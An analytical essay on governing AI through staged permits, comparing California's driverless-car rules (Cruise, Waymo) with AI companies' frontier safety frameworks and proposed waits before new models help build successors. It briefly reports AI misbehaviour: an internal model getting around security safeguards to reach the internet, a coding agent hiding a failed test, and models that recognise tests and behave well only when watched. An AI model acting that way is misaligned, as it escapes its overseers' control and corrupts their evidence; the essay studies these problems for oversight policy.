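On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull the car out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. The car was following a safety routine that is right for most minor collisions, but its designers had not foreseen this situation.

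Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. Lawyers Cruise later hired concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, saying that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

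This was a demotion to the first stage, since Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver. It took effect immediately, but it came 22 days after the crash. Cruise continued to operate without drivers in the meantime because the DMV was relying on the company for the evidence against it. Weber and Taneja's automatic demotion would have done no better if the failure had never been recorded.

Regulators had seen earlier warnings. In December 2022 the federal road safety regulator began investigating Cruise cars that had stopped in traffic. California did not then require companies to report such stops. In August 2023, after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Halving a fleet roughly halves the expected number of crashes, but it doesn't fix a flaw that all the remaining cars share.

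The 2026 rules turn such requests into formal powers. The DMV can now reduce a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a person in the car, without suspending the whole permit. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has to tell the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a danger of injury. The DMV can still suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information.

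Cars have to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, which leaves a gap in a case like Cruise's, where the dragging happened afterwards. The DMV can ask for more, but only if it knows there is something to ask for.

Regaining a suspended deployment permit is also easier than getting one in the first place. The company has to describe how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV restores the permit once it is satisfied. The rules don't automatically require new test miles, whereas Weber and Taneja's scheme requires a demoted skill to pass the whole gate again. The question of reinstatement never arose for Cruise. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following month.

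The suspension was possible partly because few people depended on the cars. San Francisco still had buses, taxis and human drivers. A state would find it much harder to suspend its only means of deciding benefit claims, because some claimants need the money for rent.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless cars are the best evidence that a machine can go through such stages and end up safer than human drivers. Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They adjusted for the areas where Waymo operates and for injuries that people never report to the police. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists.

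Insurance claims are a useful outside measure, since Waymo's staff did the work. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than among human drivers. Claims partly reflect who was at fault, whereas crash counts include crashes in which someone else hit the car.

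Critics object that average human drivers include drunk ones and people in old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car might be a fairer comparison. Di Lillo and colleagues partly answered this by comparing Waymo with human drivers in recent models. The differences were only slightly smaller, at 86 and 90 per cent, though the comparison still included careless drivers. The right comparison depends on what the state wants to know. The average driver is the right one if robotaxis replace the average trip, but using it may overstate the safety benefit if they replace professional taxi drivers.

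It is not yet clear whether Waymo's driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national human rate, one would expect about 1.9 deaths over the 170.7 million driverless miles that Waymo had covered by December 2025, with a 16 per cent chance of none, so even a perfect record would have been weak evidence. It is also hard to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles and a person in one of them died. The line included an empty Waymo, which was therefore involved in a fatal crash that it did not cause.

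Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported in late 2025 that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times that school year. Those incidents would not appear in a table of injuries, but near misses like these could warn a regulator early. They came to light through the schools' cameras rather than Waymo's statistics.

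Human help also complicates the cars' safety record. Sidley reports that a US Senate hearing drew attention to staff outside the country who remotely support robotaxis. These assistants give advice when a car is stuck but do not steer it. The safety record still reflects both the cars and the assistants, just as the benefits agent's record at stage 2 includes the work of its caseworkers. If a company doubled its fleet without hiring more assistants, its past crash rate might no longer be a good guide to its future one.

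Even allowing for these objections, an 80 or 90 per cent reduction in injuries is too large to blame on a poorly chosen comparison group, and it appears in both police and insurance data. But this result is only for Waymo. California's stages gave Waymo a way to show that its system was good, yet Cruise earned the same permits and put a worse system on the road.

### What a general agent lacks

Because a driverless car has one job, the DMV can list which roads it may use and at what hours, and can recognise when a company wants more. A general AI agent may write a program in the morning and negotiate a contract in the afternoon, so its supplier cannot list in advance the conditions under which it works. The organisation that uses the agent often can. The benefits office knows which claims and payments it means to hand over, so it could write an operational domain for its agent, though nobody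 could write one for the underlying model. This is a reason to attach permits to particular uses when the danger lies in the use. It doesn't help with dangers that come from the model itself, such as skill at breaking into computers, because they are present in every use.

Software upgrades also change a car less than they can change a general agent. A car that drives better still weighs about two tonnes and stays on the road, but an upgraded agent can gain abilities that nobody anticipated when listing the planned changes.

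Car crashes are easy to count because the police, insurers, hospitals and passers-by all hold evidence that the car company does not control. That is roughly how the truth about Cruise came out. An AI agent's failures may leave no such evidence. If an agent wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant may give up, and a coding agent that hides a failed test may leave a trace only in its supplier's logs. Somebody therefore has to create independent sources of evidence, for example by giving claimants an easy appeal and sending auditors copies of the logs.

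Most office work also lacks a known human error rate to compare AI systems with. RAND could compare driverless cars with human drivers because governments have counted road deaths for decades. Few organisations know how often their lawyers, programmers or caseworkers make a serious mistake.

The power to take a permit away may be the hardest feature to copy for general AI models. The DMV could suspend Cruise without stopping other companies' cars. But thousands of organisations may build on one general model, and suspending it would interrupt all their work at once, so a regulator would have a strong reason to hesitate. Proposals to license the most capable models would have to deal with this. A regulator could reduce the problem by restricting particular uses first, much as the DMV can now reduce the size of a fleet before it suspends a permit.

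Congress could weaken even California's power over driverless cars. In May 2026 it was considering the SELF-DRIVE Act, which would stop states from restricting automated driving systems whose makers have developed a safety case. If the act passed, a safety case written by the company could replace much of the on-road evidence that California now requires.

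## Have AI companies kept the limits they set for themselves?

The companies that build the most capable general AI models set most of the limits on them, whereas California's regulators wrote the limits on driverless cars. The companies publish these limits in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have followed.

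The frameworks grew out of if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a specific measure if one of its models reaches a specific capability. Holden Karnofsky described the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. These commitments let people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous agree on what to do if it does, and nobody has to pay for a safeguard until a model reaches the capability that requires it.

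Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and model theft if, for example, a model knew enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need.

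The benefits office's gates keep its agent at stage 2 until there is evidence that it is safe enough to move up. A simple if-then commitment instead lets a company carry on until there is evidence that its model is dangerous, so an unclear test result favours carrying on. Anthropic partly addressed this problem in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was well short of each threshold.

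### A pause with a growing exception

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever it could build larger models but could not yet follow the safety procedures they required. The one narrow exception was that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe.

Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened this escape clause. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point out that the clause was in a footnote. Anthropic would have decided for itself whether a competitor's safeguards were equivalent, whereas Germany's escape clause for government borrowing requires a vote in parliament. Anthropic did promise to press the US government for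 regulation if it ever used the clause.

The main promise also became weaker. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how the frameworks have changed, traces the original pause sentence to a passage in version 2.0 under which Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" until the required safeguards were ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Version 2.2 still contained a narrower promise that Anthropic would stop training a model at least as capable as one needing ASL-3 security until that security was in place.

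When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy, it reported four lapses of its own, which are listed on the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests had finished three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Some tests had also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. That lapse matters more than the delay because it can make a model look further from a threshold than it is. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

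In May 2025 Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time, including classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests and answers. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to cover model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. The argument is plausible, but a company struggling to meet the standard would also have had a reason to narrow it.

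The next threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required the company to write an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, and the new version did not contain that threshold.

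### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that wording. Anthropic now distinguishes between what it will do regardless of what its competitors do and what it recommends for the whole industry.

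Anthropic's unconditional commitment is modest. It will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It now only recommends security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves and a "strong argument" that a model able to automate research is safe. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. For future safeguards, Anthropic used to start from strong ones and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones, but now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

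Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while less careful developers went ahead, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It had also found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

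Williams and Freund also report the argument that Anthropic had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could have meant expensive safeguards or a pause. The benefits office would have the same problem if one failed withdrawal rehearsal meant switching off the agent for good, because managers would be tempted to grade the rehearsal generously. One remedy is to lower the stakes. Another is to keep the limit and have someone other than the managers do the grading.

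Anthropic did learn that its thresholds were ambiguous, but the point about competitors was less new to it. By its own account, it recognised when it wrote the original policy that it would probably be unable to meet the later levels alone, and it hoped that governments would be helping by then. Governments moved more slowly than it had hoped. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has not yet faced a choice between pausing alone and keeping up with competitors. It abandoned its plan before the time came to carry it out, which is earlier than Kydland and Prescott's policymaker does.

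### Was it a broken promise?

Critics accuse Anthropic of making the pause sound more binding than it was. Anthropic can reply that the escape clause was public from the start and that the company always described the policy as open to revision. Williams and Freund accept that the commitment was conditional, but think Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and failed to correct that impression. The criticism seems fair, because Anthropic put the condition on which the whole promise depended in a footnote, and a reader who saw only the opening of version 2.2 would have expected a pause.

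Williams and Freund, who published their assessment with the research organisation GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They became more positive after studying the new policy closely. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and relied on the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option to a commitment that Anthropic would not follow in practice, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

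Their argument is a good one against the old promise as Anthropic wrote it, but it doesn't rule out narrower promises that the company could have kept. They suggest some themselves, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models. Neither would have required Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued.

### What the current policy requires

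On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, as current. Under this policy, the company's duty to delay depends on its competitors. In the policy, a "highly capable" model is one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation, as Anthropic judges it | What Anthropic has promised |
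|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
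| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

The last row is the case in which Anthropic has left itself free to choose, and it is also where commercial pressure would be strongest. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning about competitors, but it means the policy constrains the company least in the circumstances for which people usually want a precommitment.

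The policy relies heavily on disclosure in place of the old limits. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk given competitors' models. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report.

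Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method of bypassing its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished in October 2026, almost three months early. So a nonbinding goal can still lead to finished work, although Anthropic chose this goal and judged for itself whether it was met.

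The policy requires an external review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic had not yet declared any model highly capable when it let METR review the August report, so it went beyond this requirement.

The new policy faced its first serious test in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build, not on those it had observed. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold.

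This fits the argument about incentives, since Anthropic declared a threshold crossed once doing so had become less burdensome. But it is a single case. It is also hard to tell what the declaration changed, because some duties apply only when a particular model crosses the threshold, and several of the others were already goals on the Roadmap.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause does not cover development. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced it in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.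 Anthropic thus held models back even after dropping its promise to pause. But the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, so competitors and customers cannot plan around it as they could around a rule.

### How many changes can a reader find?

Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping the pause, but companies also make many smaller changes. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every available version of the frameworks from all twelve developers. Seven had published more than one version. Zhu followed 710 commitments through twelve of their revisions and asked whether a reader could tell what had changed from the company's own account of each revision alone.

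Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the duty was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. Zhu then sorted the changes into three groups.

| Group | Example of a change | The company's account of it |
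|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta stopped ruling out the release of high-risk models and began to allow it with safeguards | Gave the old rule and the new one |
| Partly announced | Microsoft went from discussing improvements every six months to at least every twelve | Mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not the direction |
| Silent | OpenAI's commitment to enable outside research and government access became a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | No mention |

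Zhu calculates two rates from these groups:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight of the revisions came with an account that Zhu could check in this way. Of their 392 material changes, 118 were silent, which gives the lenient rate of 30 per cent. Another 134 were only partly announced, and counting these as well gives the strict rate of 64 per cent. Both rates exclude xAI's four revisions, for which it published no account, and the five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. Its written explanation of that version was more than 14,000 words long, according to Zhu, but 58 of the 86 material changes were silent or only partly announced.

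Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That share falls to a little under half of all material changes if the 173 new commitments are included. Neither figure measures safety, because dropping a promise to pause counts the same as holding a meeting less often.

By the strict measure, companies failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention the general subject of a weakening as of a strengthening, but less likely to make clear how it had changed. For example, Google DeepMind removed "e.g. 2x" from its definition of a substantial acceleration in AI progress and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

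Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide these changes. Changelog writers may simply be more eager to describe the safeguards they have added.

### How far to trust the count

Claude first classified the 710 rows using written rules. Zhu then checked 244 individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. When Zhu had Claude repeat the work three times, Claude used the "partly announced" label far more often, so Zhu re-examined 249 disputed rows. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30, so the strict figure is more reliable.

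Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 rows. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and whether those changes weakened a commitment. Agreement on whether companies had announced the changes was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was fully or only partly announced, and the strict rate depends on that distinction.

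Zhu was the only person who classified anything, and Claude, the model that helped, is made by Anthropic, one of the companies being graded. The results show no obvious favouritism towards Anthropic, whose two revisions had strict rates of 56 and 67 per cent, close to the average. A second human reader would still be a better check than more runs of Claude, and Zhu has published the material that reader would need. It is unclear whether 64 per cent is unusually high, because nobody has yet measured comparable documents in other industries.

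Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California already requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed. A company can satisfy either requirement with a general statement. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67 per cent for the five after it. The sample is too small to show that the law had no effect, but there is no sign that it helped.

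Listing the material changes to a framework would take little work, because the people revising it already know what they are editing. Companies might dispute which changes are material, or bury the important ones among trivial edits, as can happen in a redline. A list also wouldn't stop a company from weakening its commitments, but it would let an auditor who checks the company against its current framework see what it had promised the year before.

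### Wording that leaves room

A company can also follow its framework fully and still face few limits on what it does. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. These scores fit a point Mowshowitz (2026) makes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires.

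Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Many leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Unless a company states that level of risk, an outsider cannot tell whether it followed its framework when it went ahead.

Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, and AI companies can reasonably reply that nobody yet knows how to calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe. That excuses only some of the low scores. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of what is missing is already in some competitor's framework. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and they predate the revisions of 2026.

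Several AI companies' frameworks let them take competitors into account when they assess risk or set safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk from competitors' models. Anthropic had adopted a broader clause in October 2024, so three leading developers adopted provisions of this kind within a year.

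Each clause makes sense for the company that wrote it, because a safeguard does less good if users can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But together, the clauses could let all three companies weaken their safeguards. Suppose a fourth developer releases a model without a filter for biological weapons. OpenAI could relax its own filter in response, and the other two could then point to two competitors with weak protection instead of one. None of the three would have broken its framework. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening. Anthropic's current promise to match a competitor's better safeguards could strengthen protection, but only if a competitor improves first. Limits shared by all developers would avoid the problem, but developers may not be able to agree on any.

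### Learning or giving way?

Anthropic's policy has the best-documented record, and it is mixed. Anthropic says it built the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised and has kept them. It also replaced fixed tests with a broader argument about each model, which was reasonable because the tests had gone out of date. Its commitment to pause was weak from the beginning because Anthropic could interpret it, make exceptions to it and rewrite it.

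The share of changes that weaken a commitment is not enough to show which explanation is right for the industry as a whole. Companies that were only correcting mistakes might be expected to loosen rules about as often as they tightened them, unless they had started with too many strict and specific rules. They may have done so, because they wrote their first frameworks with little idea of what compliance would involve.

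Timing would be better evidence of whether a company weakened a commitment because the rule was badly designed or because of commercial pressure. A company can discover a bad design at any point, but commercial pressure is greatest just before the rule starts to constrain the company. Researchers could use Zhu's collection to record how close each company's models were to a threshold when it weakened the matching commitment. Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after admitting that it was hard to rule out, which would be evidence of commercial pressure. Its decision to drop the pause before reaching the higher safety levels is harder to classify. Anthropic may have seen a problem early and said so, or it may have expected a pause to hurt its business.

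It would also help to know what a company does when a rule still in force is expensive to follow. The release pause of November 2026 probably cost Anthropic revenue, which is evidence that it takes the risks seriously. But no rule in its policy clearly required the pause, so the pause isn't evidence that the company keeps costly rules.

Outsiders can also test Anthropic's explanation. If the company dropped the pause because its competitors would not match it, it should accept a binding pause once they do, or once a law requires one of everyone. If Anthropic raised a new objection at that point, its original explanation would be much harder to believe.

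## Can fixed rules limit the use of AI to build better AI?

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. This is the hardest current case for fixed rules, because a model that speeds up research also shortens the wait for the next one. If the process went far enough, it would become recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable systems, which then do the same.

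### How fast is the research going?

The most detailed outside estimate comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

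The main evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It called this guess very uncertain, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. On a simple reading of the guess, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no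 obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

A rule that depended on how much AI speeds up research would be hard to apply. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Whether a rule with a threshold of two applied would depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2, which means little as a measurement.

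Faster research also weakens rules based on fixed time intervals, such as Anthropic's schedule for risk reports. If models improve twice as fast, they improve as much in the six months allowed between reports as they used to in a year.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three kinds of figures that would help outsiders follow that development: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment.

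### Making a new model wait

In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

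Anthropic has begun a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it commits not to apply that model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Under that wording, the company can still use the model immediately for safety and security work.

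The exception is sensible, since a new model may be the best available tool for finding weaknesses in the company's network. But some work serves both security and AI development. Suppose a new model searches the company's training software for security flaws and also finds a bug that was wasting a tenth of the computing power used for training. Fixing the bug makes the next model better, even though that wasn't the purpose of the search. An auditor can check which model did a piece of work much more easily than what the work was for.

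annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a stricter rule that avoids much of this problem. Before a company uses a new version of a model, it computes a short fingerprint from the model's exact weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and files the fingerprint with an auditor. For a set number of days after that, the company may use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90.

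The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company couldn't avoid the wait by never declaring its training finished. A company that wrongly claimed a model was exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or cancel the decision. This escape clause is much narrower than the ones AI companies have written for themselves.

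Companies could keep training during the wait. annawang worries that a ban on training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. They would also build up research ideas during the ban and could apply them all at once when it ended.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. Amodei replied that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Fourteen days contains ten working days, which is how long METR had to test Claude Mythos 5.1, and METR could run only a few tests in that time. annawang adds that some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear when many agents work together or when one agent works on a task for a long time.

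Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. In the meantime, its staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

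These delays are voluntary, as is Anthropic's pause on releases, so neither is a precommitment. Anthropic may soon make a firmer commitment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it has not.

### How much time would a wait gain?

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by about 126 days, and a 14-day wait by about 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new frontier model. It is still short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable.

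A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose the old model makes research s₀ times as fast as it would be without AI, the new one makes it s₁ times as fast, and the wait lasts L days. During the wait the company does s₀L days' worth of unaided research instead of s₁L. The new model then needs (s₁ − s₀)L/s₁ days to make up the difference, so the wait delays progress by

D = L × (1 − s₀/s₁).

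If the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait before switching delays progress by 12 days. If the new model makes research four times as fast, the delay is 30 days. A wait therefore causes almost no delay after a small improvement and a longer one after a large jump in capability, which is also when testing matters most.

Gould and Bostock's figures come from a much more detailed model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures hold only if that model correctly describes how AI speeds up research, and if companies obey the rule and keep the previous AI model running throughout each wait. The true delay would be longer if new AI models turn out to be much better at research than their predecessors, and shorter if companies secretly used them early.

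The result is disappointing by Amodei's own standard. He had argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. Häggström, who wants development to stop, supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

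Defenders of the wait can reply that it also gives staff time to discover that a new model is untrustworthy before that model has influenced its successor, so total delay is the wrong measure. Two months of good testing could be valuable for this even if superintelligence arrived on the same date. This is a reasonable defence of a 60-day wait, but it is less convincing for a 14-day wait because so little testing can be done in that time.

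A longer lag would slow progress more. The AI Futures Project has discussed allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, researchers would have to do without as much progress as used to take about a year and a half.

### A limit based on prediction

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes a limit on the models themselves. The limit is based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

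A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its log-perplexity is

ℓ = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N,

and its perplexity is e^ℓ. Researchers also call ℓ the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Then ℓ is about 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A lower score is better.

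OpenAI measures its models on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The table lists scores from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), along with the typical probability of the correct token that each score implies if the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
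|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative capabilities, not yet known |

Pachocki argues that ordinary benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful, while perplexity has remained informative. Perplexity also applies no matter how much of the research AI has done. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural basis for limits. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes her remark and an objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A company could therefore know that it was approaching a score of 0.70 and still not know what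 to test for.

Developers would commit to staying within a shared limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes down. He expects current methods of checking a model's aims to work less well as models improve, and he expects models to get better at recognising tests.

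Unlike the benefits office, which asks its agent for a good record, Pachocki asks people to show that they can monitor the next model. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass the office's gate, but its good behaviour would not be enough to pass Pachocki's.

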